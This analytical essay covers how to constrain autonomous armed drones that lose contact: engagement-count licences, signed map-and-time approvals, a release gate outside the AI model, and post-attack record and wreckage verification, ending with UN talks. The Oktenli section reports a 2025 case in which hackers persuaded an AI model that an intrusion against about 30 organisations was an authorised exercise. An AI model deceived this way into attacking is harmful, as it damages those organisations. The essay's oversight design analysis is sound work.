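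Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, already covers more than 100,000 of them. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Three days later its chief executive told a Senate committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks are affordable and would give investigators leads, but have significant shortcomings that policymakers have neglected.

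None of this tests the part of offline licensing that matters for a weapon, which is that the licence makes the chip itself stop even if nobody can reach it. Fleet Intelligence instead relies on auditors to act on the evidence it supplies.

### Counting attacks instead of clock cycles

A count is most useful on a weapon that can attack several times, such as a drone that drops bombs and returns or an uncrewed boat with missiles, rather than on a drone that explodes on its target. The approvers would sign a licence allowing one named weapon, say, three engagements. Before each attack, the component that releases the bomb would check the licence, burn one fuse and only then release. If it released the bomb first, a power failure before the fuse burned would leave the attack uncounted, whereas a failure after burning the fuse first would only make the unit lose an engagement it never used.

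A hundred spare fuses is a tight limit for a chip that may need a new licence every week for years, but it is more than enough for most drones, since few will survive a hundred attacks. Burnt fuses also keep the count when the battery is flat, so the allowance isn't lost.

The biggest advantage of counting uses over setting an expiry date is that the weapon doesn't need to know the time. A stopped clock, a false satellite signal or a long period of jamming doesn't change the count. Approvers also know the largest number of attacks each licence allows, which matters when events move fast. During the 2024 martial law in South Korea, a weapon with a licence for one engagement could have attacked at most once. Weapons at a home base could hold no licensed engagements until they left for the front.

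How well the cap limits harm depends on how an engagement is defined. If one engagement can mean either a single grenade or a salvo of eight rockets, a licence for three could permit anything from three grenades to 24 rockets. The licence would have to count each munition or state how many the weapon may release per engagement.

Counting uses also gives the enemy a new way to disarm the weapon, because cheap decoys can run down the count even though jamming can't. If a drone is licensed for three strikes, three convincing plywood tanks could use them all up. The drone then couldn't strike again until it regained contact with its approvers, however much ammunition it had left.

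The worst drawback is that unused permissions don't expire. If a drone has two engagements left when a ceasefire begins, it still has two a month later. Outage tolerance is therefore unlimited, but refusal delay has no upper limit either, because a refusal that never arrives may never take effect.

### A thousand drones with three engagements each

Suppose 1,000 reusable drones lose contact just after receiving new licences, and an approver refuses further attacks a minute later. Each drone can attack immediately and then once every 12 hours. Under a credential that lasts 78 hours and doesn't limit the number of uses, each drone could attack seven times, at hours 0, 12, 24 and so on up to 72.

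| Limit in the licence | Most attacks after the refusal | When the last one could happen |
|---|---|---|
| 78 hours, no count | 1,000 × 7 = 7,000 | Within 78 hours |
| Three engagements, no expiry | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 | At any later date |
| Three engagements and 78 hours | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 | Within 78 hours |

The expiry date makes a difference when the unit attacks slowly or waits. If each drone attacks once in the 78 hours, 2,000 engagements remain, and the expiry date prevents the unit from keeping them for the next war or for a coup. It does not lower the maximum, because a unit attacking as fast as it can would use all three of each drone's engagements in the first 24 hours.

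An expiry date brings back the need for a trustworthy clock, but a count limits the damage a false clock can do. A unit that held its clocks back could use its 3,000 engagements after the expiry date, but it could not exceed that number.

These totals are for the whole force. Because each licence names one weapon, a unit cannot move engagements from idle drones to busy ones. If 200 drones crash before attacking, their 600 engagements are lost. Commanders would find this wasteful and would probably ask for a larger allowance on every drone.

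### Saving licences for later

The example assumes that each drone starts with only three engagements. Over a long campaign a unit could build up many more. If approvers send every drone three engagements a week and it uses one, then after ten weeks the unit has saved

1,000 × (3 − 1) × 10 = 20,000 engagements.

The rule that licence numbers must rise doesn't stop a unit from saving up licences, because the unit can use them in order. Petrie recognises the same problem with AI chips, whose owners could save licences and keep using the chips after a regulator stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, the regulator could require attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

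On a weapon, this could lead a commander to attack something just to qualify for the next licence. It would be better for the weapon to send a signed statement of how many engagements it has left, and for the approvers to send only enough to bring it back to three. A drone that had used one would receive one, and the whole force would never hold more than 3,000. The approvers would have to wait for that statement before sending anything, so a unit that could receive messages but not transmit would get no new engagements.

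Topping up protects against a unit that hoards, but a leader with the signing key can issue more. Petrie suggests requiring each licence to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of them such as two thirds. For weapons, each independent signer would also need its own record of the total issued, because otherwise one office could present the same request several times as routine replacements.

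### A licensed processor can aim at anything

Most drones would probably fall outside the chip laws. CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act excludes consumer hardware and "edge devices", which, like a drone's computer, work away from data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open whether an international scheme should cover every chip above a performance threshold or only those for certain users, and whether it should exempt consumer processors. If the scheme exempted them, a developer could build a drone around an unlicensed chip from a games console or phone.

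A licensed chip would still compute whatever its owner asked, and its meter would count cycles the same way whether the software was tracking a tank or an ambulance. A key sealed to approved software would restrict which program does the tracking, and a count of engagements would limit how often the weapon attacks. But a drone licensed for three engagements could use them all on ambulances without breaking its licence. To prevent that, the approval must describe the permitted targets in a form that the weapon can compare with what its sensors detect.

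## Approvals loaded before launch: target, map and clock

A drone that is out of contact can still check its apparent target, estimated position and clock time against a stored approval, so approvers can limit an attack by target, place and time without a link. Drones that choose their own targets already fly with such limits, though some of the limits are very loose.

### Drones that choose a target inside a set area

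In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. People had defined the mission and started the system, and a standby pilot never had to step in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map drawn by a human.

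The software came from a Swedish company, and Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives a fuller account of what is probably the same demonstration. The drone it describes has a different name from the one in the press reports, but the place matches, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* links the target-selection software to the same winter event. The drone's computer searched 30 video frames a second for objects and estimated each one's distance from its apparent size. It then gave each object a weighted score, and the drone flew towards the one with the highest. Single distance estimates were wrong by 0.5 to 5 percent, but averaging brought the estimated position within one or two metres of the true one.

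The test is good evidence that a small, cheap computer can find and rank vehicles without help, but weak evidence about jamming, because the link stayed up throughout. Scaleout also lists GPS drift among its sources of error, which suggests the drone had satellite navigation. The company describes the ranking in detail but not the map boundary, so it is unclear how the drone enforced it.

A reported Ukrainian test had a looser limit. Ten drones cut their link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The claim comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He says in Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* that within the chosen area "everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, the drones were restricted to an area but not to a type of target.

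Russia may be doing something similar. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians, Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports. Ukrainian investigators think that operators programmed only the approximate location and that onboard AI then looked for objects such as propane tanks. One researcher says in Digi.no's article of the same title that the best evidence for this is the Nvidia chips in the wreckage. The chips could have run such software, but they don't prove that it chose this target.

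### A directive written before the mission

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that people decide in advance how a weapon should act if it loses contact. Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients since the 1970s have signed advance care directives telling doctors which treatments they would refuse after losing the ability to decide. An advance control directive would similarly govern a machine during a stated period when nobody can intervene.

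Most of Devitt's proposal concerns the deliberation. A commander works through scenarios with lawyers, simulation experts, decision scientists, engineers and people with operational experience. The simulations slow down fast engagements so that the team can examine each decision, and speed up slow patrols to hold its attention. The commander then signs a directive that covers the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the permitted missions, the legal obligations, the commander's attitude to risk and who answers for which function. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should also have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

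A medical directive is invalid if the patient signed it based on misleading information. Devitt applies the same test to commanders and concludes that one who received only partial information, chosen to serve another person's agenda, has not made a free decision and is not morally responsible for it. A computer that checks a commander's signature can't detect whether the commander was misled in this way.

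Devitt concedes that many studies have failed to link care directives to better outcomes, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possible change. Devitt answers that planners can restrict a machine to the functions they can foresee, and that the machine can't change its mind about the agreement. But when a care directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or doctor can interpret it. A jammed weapon has nobody to interpret its directive, so it needs a rule that stops it whenever the situation falls outside that directive.

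Devitt argues only that a force which considers a weapon justified should have to write such a directive for it, and does not endorse any particular weapon. The directive is a legal document for people. A drone can't act on a phrase like "the commander's values", so someone has to turn the relevant parts into quantities that a computer can compare.

### Map cells with a ceiling on autonomy

Places and times are easy to turn into such quantities. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, builds a scheme on them in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). It works as follows:

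1. Testers give each type of weapon a certified rating for how well it can carry out a given task by itself.
2. A commander divides the battlefield into cells and gives each one a risk class, a ceiling on autonomy and a time window.
3. Staff load this map onto the weapon before launch.
4. The weapon changes its mode when it crosses a line on the map or when its clock reaches a set moment.
5. When a window ends, the weapon falls to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a fresh map.

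In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack one class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and a human would have to control an attack by any other drone.

Carey also considers a simpler arrangement, used on American warships with the Aegis air-defence system, in which the commander picks a set of rules for the whole ship and the system follows it. A drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one flight, so no single set of rules suits the whole flight, and changing the rules on the way requires a link. Armed forces already mark out no-fire areas and "kill boxes", blocks of the map that they open and close for attacks at set times, so staff would be adding one more property to maps they know how to draw.

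Carey calls the requirement for a human to approve every attack "effectively dead" because of jamming and the number of drones in Ukraine. That is too strong, since Carey accepts that fibre-optic drones keep their link and that a human can still approve attacks where jamming is light. The scheme doesn't depend on Carey's claim, because map cells could also limit a weapon whose pilot normally approves each target.

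### A check outside the AI model

A map loaded before launch restrains a weapon only if something on board enforces it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute (2026) that the AI model should not be what enforces it. In an attack disclosed in November 2025, hackers got an AI model to treat their operation as an authorized defensive exercise, and the model carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organisations. Oktenli concludes that a safeguard inside the model will miss what the model misses.

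Oktenli would therefore put the decision in a separate mechanism at the point of action, preferably tied to hardware that the model doesn't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a limited time and abort if it still lacked authority when the time ran out. The required authority would also depend on the stakes. A drone might gather more sensor data by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a human's explicit consent. Jamming would block that consent, so the drone would not strike.

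The separate mechanism, or gate, can check a signature, a time or a count without the vision model, but it relies on that model to judge whether an object is a howitzer. Devitt gives the example of a model that classifies cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence. A second, separately trained model would catch some of these mistakes, but a good decoy may fool both.

### What one approval contains

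Suppose two approvers want to let one reusable drone attack enemy artillery for 40 minutes. They can make each field of their approval narrow or broad.

| Field | Narrow value | Broad value | What the broad value adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Drone 417 | Any drone in the brigade | The unit can load copies onto every drone it has |
| Software | One hash | Any version the brigade signs | The unit can change how the drone recognises targets |
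| Target class | Self-propelled howitzer | Any military vehicle | Supply trucks and army ambulances |
| Cells | A and C, each 2 km square | One box 20 km square | The villages and roads in between |
| Position error | At most 250 m | No limit | Attacks outside the cells |
| Window | 14:00 to 14:40 | One week | People and troops who arrive later |
| Engagements | 2 | 50 | Repeated attacks after one wrong judgment |
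| Signatures | Two approvers with different superiors | Two officers under one commander | One person can order both signatures |

The gate would use the approval in this order:

1. Before launch, it checks both signatures, the weapon's identity and the software hash, and confirms that nobody has used this approval before.
2. In flight, the targeting software proposes an attack and supplies the target's class and estimated position.
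3. The gate checks that the class is on the list, that the target lies inside a permitted cell even after allowing for position error, that the window is open and that at least one engagement remains.
4. It deducts one engagement and releases the bomb. If any check fails, it releases nothing.

Both approvers have to sign the complete file, including the map. If the signatures covered only a reference to "the current map", the unit could swap in another map and the signatures would still be valid.

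The effects of broad fields in an approval multiply. An approval for two engagements allows 1,000 if it names any drone in a brigade that has 500. The narrow cells and window cover 8 square kilometres for 40 minutes, or about 5.3 square-kilometre-hours. The broad ones cover 400 square kilometres for 168 hours, or 67,200 square-kilometre-hours, 12,600 times as much.

A wider area also makes a given vision model more dangerous. Suppose the model mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a howitzer, and that its mistakes are independent. Then

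chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

where n is the number of civilian vehicles it sees. With 20 vehicles the chance is 2 percent, and with 2,000 it is 86 percent. Tests that measure only the model's error rate therefore don't show how safe an approval is. The approvers also need an estimate of how much civilian traffic the drone will see.

### Three cells and one clean signal

Cells A, B and C lie in a row from west to east. A is farmland, B contains a village that the drone is not allowed to attack, and C is woodland. The drone flies along the middle of the row at 20 metres a second, so it spends 100 seconds in each cell. An enemy jams satellite navigation just as the drone enters A. In this example, the drone's estimate of its position could be wrong by up to one metre in any direction for every second since the jamming began. Real drift depends on the sensors and may be much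 smaller or larger.

At 80 seconds the drone detects a howitzer that appears to be 1,950 metres into cell A, just short of the border. The error may be as much as 80 metres, so the howitzer could be anywhere between 1,870 and 2,030 metres from the western edge. Because that range extends into the village cell, the gate blocks the attack.

The drone has no permission to attack while crossing B, and it doesn't regain permission immediately on reaching C. It estimates that it enters C at 200 seconds, but its position estimate could be off by 200 metres, so the gate allows attacks only on targets that appear to be more than 200 metres inside C.

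At 245 seconds the drone starts tracking a howitzer near the middle of C, and the gate would permit an attack. Five seconds later, before the drone is overhead, its position error reaches the approval's limit of 250 metres, and the permission ends at once. The howitzer would still be inside C even in the worst case, but the approvers set the limit because they don't trust the drone's own estimate of its error after that long without a fix.

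At 260 seconds, when the drone is above the howitzer, it receives one clean satellite signal, which places it inside C with an accuracy of five metres. If the software restores permission as soon as the position error drops below 250 metres, the drone can bomb immediately.

The signal may be genuine, or someone with a transmitter may have imitated it. The drone can reject any position more than 260 metres from its own estimate. But a false position that passes this test could still be 520 metres from the true one, because the two could be on opposite sides of the estimate, each 260 metres away.

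Oktenli's second article for the Modern War Institute gives a rule for this moment: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A drone should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after the evidence has been good for some time, or after an independent source or an operator has confirmed it. Otherwise an enemy could affect when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Pulsed jamming can also take fewer resources than constant jamming and be harder to locate. Even without an enemy, an error that hovers around 250 metres would make the permission switch on and off repeatedly. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching on and off at different temperatures.

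For the example drone, the rule could require that the position error stay below 50 metres for 30 seconds and that the camera match a road or river on a stored map. One clean signal would not satisfy either condition. Oktenli does not specify the numbers, because a defensive weapon under mass attack needs to recover faster than a drone that loiters near civilians.

Even when the signal is genuine, the drone flies another 600 metres during a 30-second wait, which leaves it 200 metres from the edge of C with the howitzer well behind it. It then has to turn round, which it can do if it has enough battery and the window is still open.

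The delay also protects less against deliberate false signals than against accidental ones. An enemy who can imitate a satellite signal for one second can probably do so for 30, so for navigation the match with the stored map matters more than the delay. The delay is more useful against smoke or brief errors in the vision model, which often pass within seconds.

Oktenli adds that a recovered permission should apply only to the evidence that justified it. The drone would have to identify the howitzer again, since another vehicle may have taken its place. The Swedish software shows why permission to attack needs a separate rule from steering. When the software loses sight of a target, it steers to the last known position, then resumes the final approach once it detects the target again above a confidence threshold. That is sensible for steering, but if the same threshold also controlled the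 bomb release, a high-confidence detection in one video frame could be enough to restore permission to attack.

### What a second signature adds

The second approver can refuse an approval with a 20-kilometre box, notice that cell C contains a campsite, or ask why the software hash has changed. Requiring a second approver protects against a careless colleague and, if the two have different superiors, against a commander who wants to misuse the drone. Neither approver can account for events that happen after they sign.

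Suppose that a share u of the harmful mistakes in approvals comes from changes after signing, and that each approver independently misses 20 percent of the others. With n approvers,

share of harmful mistakes that get through = u + (1 − u) × 0.2ⁿ.

If u is 30 percent, one approver lets through 44 percent, two let through 33 percent and three let through 31 percent. Adding more approvers cannot bring the share below 30 percent, but shortening the windows could, because it leaves less time for anything to change.

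The assumption of independence is optimistic, because if both approvers look at the same map from the same intelligence staff, they will often miss the same campsite. A second approver with a separate source of information, such as a civilian office that tracks where refugees are, would catch more of these mistakes than another officer in the same headquarters.

If an approver regrets the decision, the refusal delay can last until the window closes. In the example, this is at most 40 minutes once the window has opened, but it can be longer if the approvers sign well before 14:00.

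### Jamming creates a sanctuary

If a weapon loses permission when its evidence is poor, an enemy can protect its forces by jamming. Oktenli replies that keeping the permission does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It could still navigate, keep a target in view, relay data or return home, and might attack some types of target that several of its own sensors can confirm.

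This is a sound argument against ignoring bad evidence, but an enemy can still protect its guns by jamming. The example drone is allowed to attack for 250 seconds after losing satellite navigation, long enough to fly 5 kilometres. The guns are therefore safe from this drone if the jamming starts more than 5 kilometres away from them.

The effect is larger in the belt that Carey describes, where drones make movement extremely dangerous for about 25 kilometres on each side of the front. A drone that crosses all of it at 20 metres a second without a fix would be flying for 1,250 seconds and could be 1,250 metres off course. Carey calls drift a quantity that engineers can characterise, and would not certify a drone to attack by itself in a cell where its error exceeds what the cell tolerates. That is the right rule, but it may exclude many cells. If a cell of side s is surrounded by forbidden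 ground and the error is e, the drone can attack only in the inner part, so

usable share of the cell = (1 − 2e/s)².

| Position error | Cell 500 m square | Cell 2 km square | Cell 5 km square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 250 m | 0% | 56% | 81% |
| 1,250 m | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Small cells describe the ground most accurately, but they are the first to become useless as a jammed drone's navigation gets worse. Better navigation, such as a camera that regularly matches the ground with a stored map, would keep them usable. Without it, commanders who want their drones to work under jamming will draw larger cells.

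### Maps go stale

Cell C may be empty at 14:00, as the approvers believed, but occupied by 14:15. A person walking at 5 km/h can get from the edge of a 2-kilometre cell to its centre in 12 minutes, and a car at 50 km/h can do it in 72 seconds. Nobody can therefore guarantee that a cell will stay empty for a 40-minute window unless troops or rivers close it off.

Carey accepts that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work". Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as commanders decide on them. Both would help before launch, but not once a drone is in the air without a link, because it keeps the map it left with.

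The drone can correct an old map only with its own sensors, and it should be allowed to do so only to add restrictions. If the camera shows people near the howitzer, the gate can treat cell C as forbidden. But the gate should keep cell B closed even if the camera shows no people in the village, because the camera can't see people indoors from above and the approvers never agreed to open that cell.

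### Commanders sign wide boxes

Carey objects to approval of each attack partly because an operator who has only seconds to judge a machine's proposal is merely signing off on it. Approving areas on a map could lead to the same problem. A stretch of front 20 kilometres long and 25 kilometres deep contains 125 cells, each 2 kilometres square. With 40-minute approval windows, each cell needs 36 decisions a day, or 4,500 across all the cells. At two minutes per decision, each approver would need 150 hours a day.

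With 12-hour windows, there would be only 250 decisions, or a little over eight hours of work. Carey correctly writes that commanders can choose a level of detail that a human can deliberately review, but that level then depends on how much time the approvers have, regardless of the danger on the ground. Busy approvers, drifting drones and the wish not to waste a mission all make large cells and long windows more likely.

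One way to resist this is to approve only the cells that a mission needs. The example drone needs two, which its approvers can study properly. An army that launches hundreds of drones a day would need many approvers to work this way, or would have to reserve the method for drones that choose their own targets and let pilots select targets for the rest.

Designers could also build upper limits into the gate, so that it rejects any approval for more than, say, 10 square kilometres or two hours. A tired approver could not exceed these limits, but a government could raise them if it alone approved updates to the gate's software.

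### Rebuilding permission from current evidence

Devitt and Carey both rely during the mission on a judgment made before it. Fernandez (2026), in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, rejects this for software agents such as programs that transfer money. Authority never persists in this model, so before each step the system tries to derive permission from current facts, without consulting earlier grants. It may then allow the full action, allow a narrower one or refuse. If the system lacks a fact it needs, it halts or defers the action.

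Fernandez's argument starts from the limits of attestation. A system can prove that a measurement is genuine but can never measure everything that matters to an action, so an unmeasured fact can always make the action wrong even though every check succeeds. In the drone example, the signatures, hash, position and time may all be correct while a family shelters under the trees in cell C.

The theorem is sound but follows almost directly from its assumption that some relevant facts are always unavailable. It also applies to Fernandez's own model, which can use only observable facts. The model can halt when a fact on its list of requirements is missing, but not when the missing fact is one nobody thought to list. The model's practical advantage is that designers have to write down which facts the system must have before it acts and which it merely assumes.

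On a weapon, the principle can lead to two opposite designs. If the required facts include an approver's current consent, a jammed weapon can never attack. If they don't, the weapon's own sensor readings are enough to permit an attack, and no approver is needed. A camera can show that a howitzer is present, but not that someone with the authority to approve its destruction has done so.

The two approaches can work together if the stored approval sets the outer limit and current evidence can only narrow it:

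permitted now = permitted by the approval and supported by current evidence.

Oktenli's rule is consistent with this, since a drone that recovers a permission never gets more authority than its approvers signed for. The gate would repeat the calculation before each release, so an approval valid for the first howitzer would not automatically cover the second.

This arrangement handles changes the drone can sense, such as people entering a cell or a drifting position, but not reasons for refusal that change nothing on the ground. If the two sides agree to a ceasefire at 14:10, the howitzer in cell C looks the same as before, and a drone that hasn't received the news may attack it until 14:40.

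## Records checked after the attack

If a jammed drone bombs a howitzer after a ceasefire has begun, investigators can still ask who approved the attack, what limits applied and whether anyone was in contact with the drone. Two physicists have proposed enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons through such investigations.

Their reason is that inspectors can't see autonomy from the outside. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, write that making a remotely controlled weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a switch in its software. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreigners read that software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that even if they did, the owner could upload another version soon after the inspectors left. Older treaties could rely on physical differences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control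 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Russian missiles that looked identical but had different warheads, only one of which was banned.

Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes that a state should have to prove only that a human controlled each attack, not that its weapons lack autonomous software.

### Black boxes and glass boxes

The scheme works as follows:

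1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, who might each need a personal physical key to operate the weapon. The weapon records its own data.
2. The state keeps these full records in its own "black boxes".
3. A "glass box" at the station stores a hash of the station's record with the time of the command to attack. Its hardware and software are public, hence the name.
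4. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot and stores its time with a hash of the weapon's data.
5. Immediately after the engagement, the station sends its hash and time over the link, and the weapon's glass box stores them.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, test the glass boxes and copy the hashes. They could also download hashes from a national server.
7. Later, the inspectors request the full records of selected attacks, hash them again and compare the results.

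The hashes reveal nothing about the attacks, so copying the inspectors' database would not help a thief. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar use of cryptography, which would let states enforce warhead limits while keeping their secrets.

Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, before requesting the original records, so that the records no longer help an enemy. Inspectors could choose which attacks to check at random or in response to suspicious signs, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that splits into more groups than the state could have operators for. Random choice is probably more dependable because it doesn't require an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no state has ever used them, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*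 (2025).

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box hashed it, but not that the record was true. The state also has sole custody of the glass boxes between visits, so they must resist tampering by their owner, just as a lock inside a bomb must. Sending hashes abroad every day would leave the state less time to rewrite them.

Altmann considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. This is plausible for large drones that return to base, but less so for an army that loses 10,000 small drones a month, since the 2013 scheme would require it to register every armed drone and open each one's glass box to inspection.

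### An intact link

Suppose an operator orders a reusable drone to bomb a truck at 14:03:10. The drone releases the bomb at 14:03:12 and receives the station's hash a second later. Inspectors can then check that the command came before the release, since a later command couldn't have caused it. They can also check that the station's hash is in the drone's glass box, which shows that this drone was in contact with this station around the time of the attack.

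The first check depends on clocks that agree to within two seconds. If the drone's clock is three seconds slow, it records the release at 14:03:09, before the command, and a lawful attack looks like a violation. If the drone fires by itself and an operator presses the button a moment later, a fast clock could hide the violation. The two boxes would have to compare clocks regularly while they were in contact.

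Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and they aim for records that are hard to forge. A state could seat an operator at a console to approve whatever the drone had already chosen. The video would show a hand on the controls, but inspectors would have to judge from the timing and the images whether the operator had really made a decision.

### A link jammed after lock-on

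Suppose the operator locks the drone onto the truck at 14:03:10 and jamming starts two seconds later. The drone follows the truck and drops its bomb at 14:03:28. The station has a record of the lock, but the record's hash can't reach the drone after the attack. The drone's glass box therefore shows a release with no hash from a station, as it would if the drone had chosen the truck itself.

The station's record shows that someone selected a target at 14:03:10, but not that the selection reached this drone. A unit that let its drones choose their own targets could still create the same record by entering a selection at a console each time.

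The station could send a first hash with the lock instead of waiting until after the engagement. The drone would then carry proof of a connection 18 seconds before the release. If the drone returned to base, its stored video could also show whether it had followed the same truck or switched to another. Video of the same truck throughout, together with the proof of connection, would be good evidence that the attack was semi-autonomous in the American sense.

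If the link fails before the lock, there is no hash to send, and inspectors need a rule for interpreting the gap. If they treat every missing hash as a violation, an enemy could incriminate a law-abiding force by jamming it, but accepting jamming as an excuse would let a force switch off its own link and claim it was jammed. Unlike a drone in flight, inspectors have time to look for other evidence. They can compare the logs of other drones in the area and ask the opposing side when and where it was jamming. If twenty drones kept their links and only the one that hit a bus lost contact, jamming is a less convincing explanation.

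### A weapon destroyed in its own attack

When a drone explodes on its target, its glass box is lost too. Altmann sketches a variant for such weapons in which the drone sends its data to the station before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes. Altmann lists the detailed rules as future work.

The variant depends on the link more than the original scheme does. If jamming cuts off a drone 500 metres from its target, the record stops 18 seconds before impact, so it may show the lock but not what the drone hit. A fibre-optic drone could send its data almost until impact, as long as its cable held.

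The variant also removes an independent check. In the original scheme, a cheating state has to make the records in two separate boxes agree. In the variant, both hashes come from one station, which could fabricate the drone's data as well as its own. The drone could sign its data with a key inside its glass box before sending them, which would let inspectors tell genuine data from data fabricated at the station. Even so, the scheme is weakest for the explosive first-person-view drones that both armies in Ukraine use in huge numbers.

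### What a stored approval can prove

A drone that chooses its own target under a pre-loaded approval breaks the rule Gubrud and Altmann want to enforce, however good its records are. Those records could still show whether the drone stayed within the approval's limits.

The approvers should give a hash of the signed approval to an outside party before launch, because otherwise they could write a suitable approval after a bad attack and backdate it. If the drone returns, its log can show which approval it used, what its sensors reported, and whether the release mechanism made each check before dropping the bomb. Its images may also show that the target identified as a howitzer was a tractor.

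The drone's log can't prove that a human chose the target, or that the approvers still agreed at the time of the attack. Suppose an approver sent a refusal at 14:10 and the drone attacked at 14:20. The approver's log would show that the message went out, and the drone's log would show that none arrived. Both logs would look the same whether an enemy had jammed the message or the unit had disconnected the antenna. The position in the drone's log could also be wrong, because the drone calculates it from satellite signals that can be faked.

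### Evidence from wreckage

All of this requires the state that launched the weapon to cooperate. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes a method that doesn't, because investigators work from drones they recover and from behaviour they can observe. They would look at:

- how quickly the drones reacted, since a response much faster than a human's suggests that a computer made the decision;
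- how many drones attacked together, and whether they adapted to events in a way that a pre-programmed route can't explain;
- flight logs, images and video stored on a recovered drone;
- its parts, above all whether it could receive commands and whether it has a chip designed for AI.

If a drone can't receive commands, that is strong evidence that it was autonomous. Kallenborn treats a missing AI chip as strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous, but the presence of one as weak evidence that it was, because the chip may only have helped a piloted drone follow a locked target. A missing chip may be weaker evidence for small drones, because an ordinary processor may be enough for autonomy, as Mittelsteadt warns in the CSET report *AI Verification* (2021).

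Jamming can strengthen this kind of evidence because the defenders know when their jammers were on. If a radio-controlled drone flew through heavy jamming for ten minutes and then hit a truck that had just arrived, a pilot probably didn't select that truck. If the jamming lasted only 18 seconds, either the pilot or the drone could have selected it, and the wreck would look the same.

The method is limited because military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators have fewer reference copies of their software than of commercial drones' software. The side that recovers the wreck is also often the victim of the attack and has its own reasons to accuse the attacker. Kallenborn claims only that such checks could strengthen norms and deter the worst uses.

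### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt tries to make inspection before an attack more acceptable by limiting what inspectors see. A state would divide the weapon into secret "quarantine zones" and open "verification zones". Inspectors would assume that AI controls everything in the secret zones. They would read the code of the firing system and trace where its commands can come from. A small program called a checkpoint would filter what passes between the zones. It might let a navigation AI pass on coordinates but block an order to fire from the same AI.

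Dividing up a weapon this way partly answers the objection that software inspections are too intrusive, although current weapons may be too interconnected for it. It doesn't stop the owner from changing the software later. Mittelsteadt accepts that inspections give certainty only "in the very short term" and suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it at the next visit. A device on the weapon could also broadcast fresh hashes to an observer, but that needs a communications link and might reveal the weapon's position. A weapon that measures its own software on a schedule could store the results instead.

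Another proposal is a sensor that measures the faint electromagnetic signals a processor gives off and reports when the pattern changes. In research, a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. But Mittelsteadt lists radar jamming equipment among the things that could disturb the readings, so the sensor might raise false alarms in the conditions where inspectors most need it.

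Attack records would be most useful alongside inspected code. The checkpoint's hash shows which commands the weapon could accept, and the record shows which command it received. If the checkpoint accepts only orders signed at a console, a release without such an order would suggest tampering or a fault.

### No treaty to send inspectors

No international body has the power to collect these hashes. A UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years drafting possible rules. One of its drafts, *Rolling text* (2025), recommends limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements, much the same limits that a pre-loaded approval can contain. For incidents that may break the laws of war, it requires only "effective internal mechanisms" of investigation and reporting. It doesn't provide for outside inspectors or require states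 to keep a record of each attack.

A later draft, from July 2026, came closer by requiring the operation of these weapons to be traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group adopted its final report in September. Austria then complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

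In November 2026 the member states gave the experts two more years to work out an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks run by consensus, so any one of 128 countries can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Inspections under a binding treaty are therefore years away at best.

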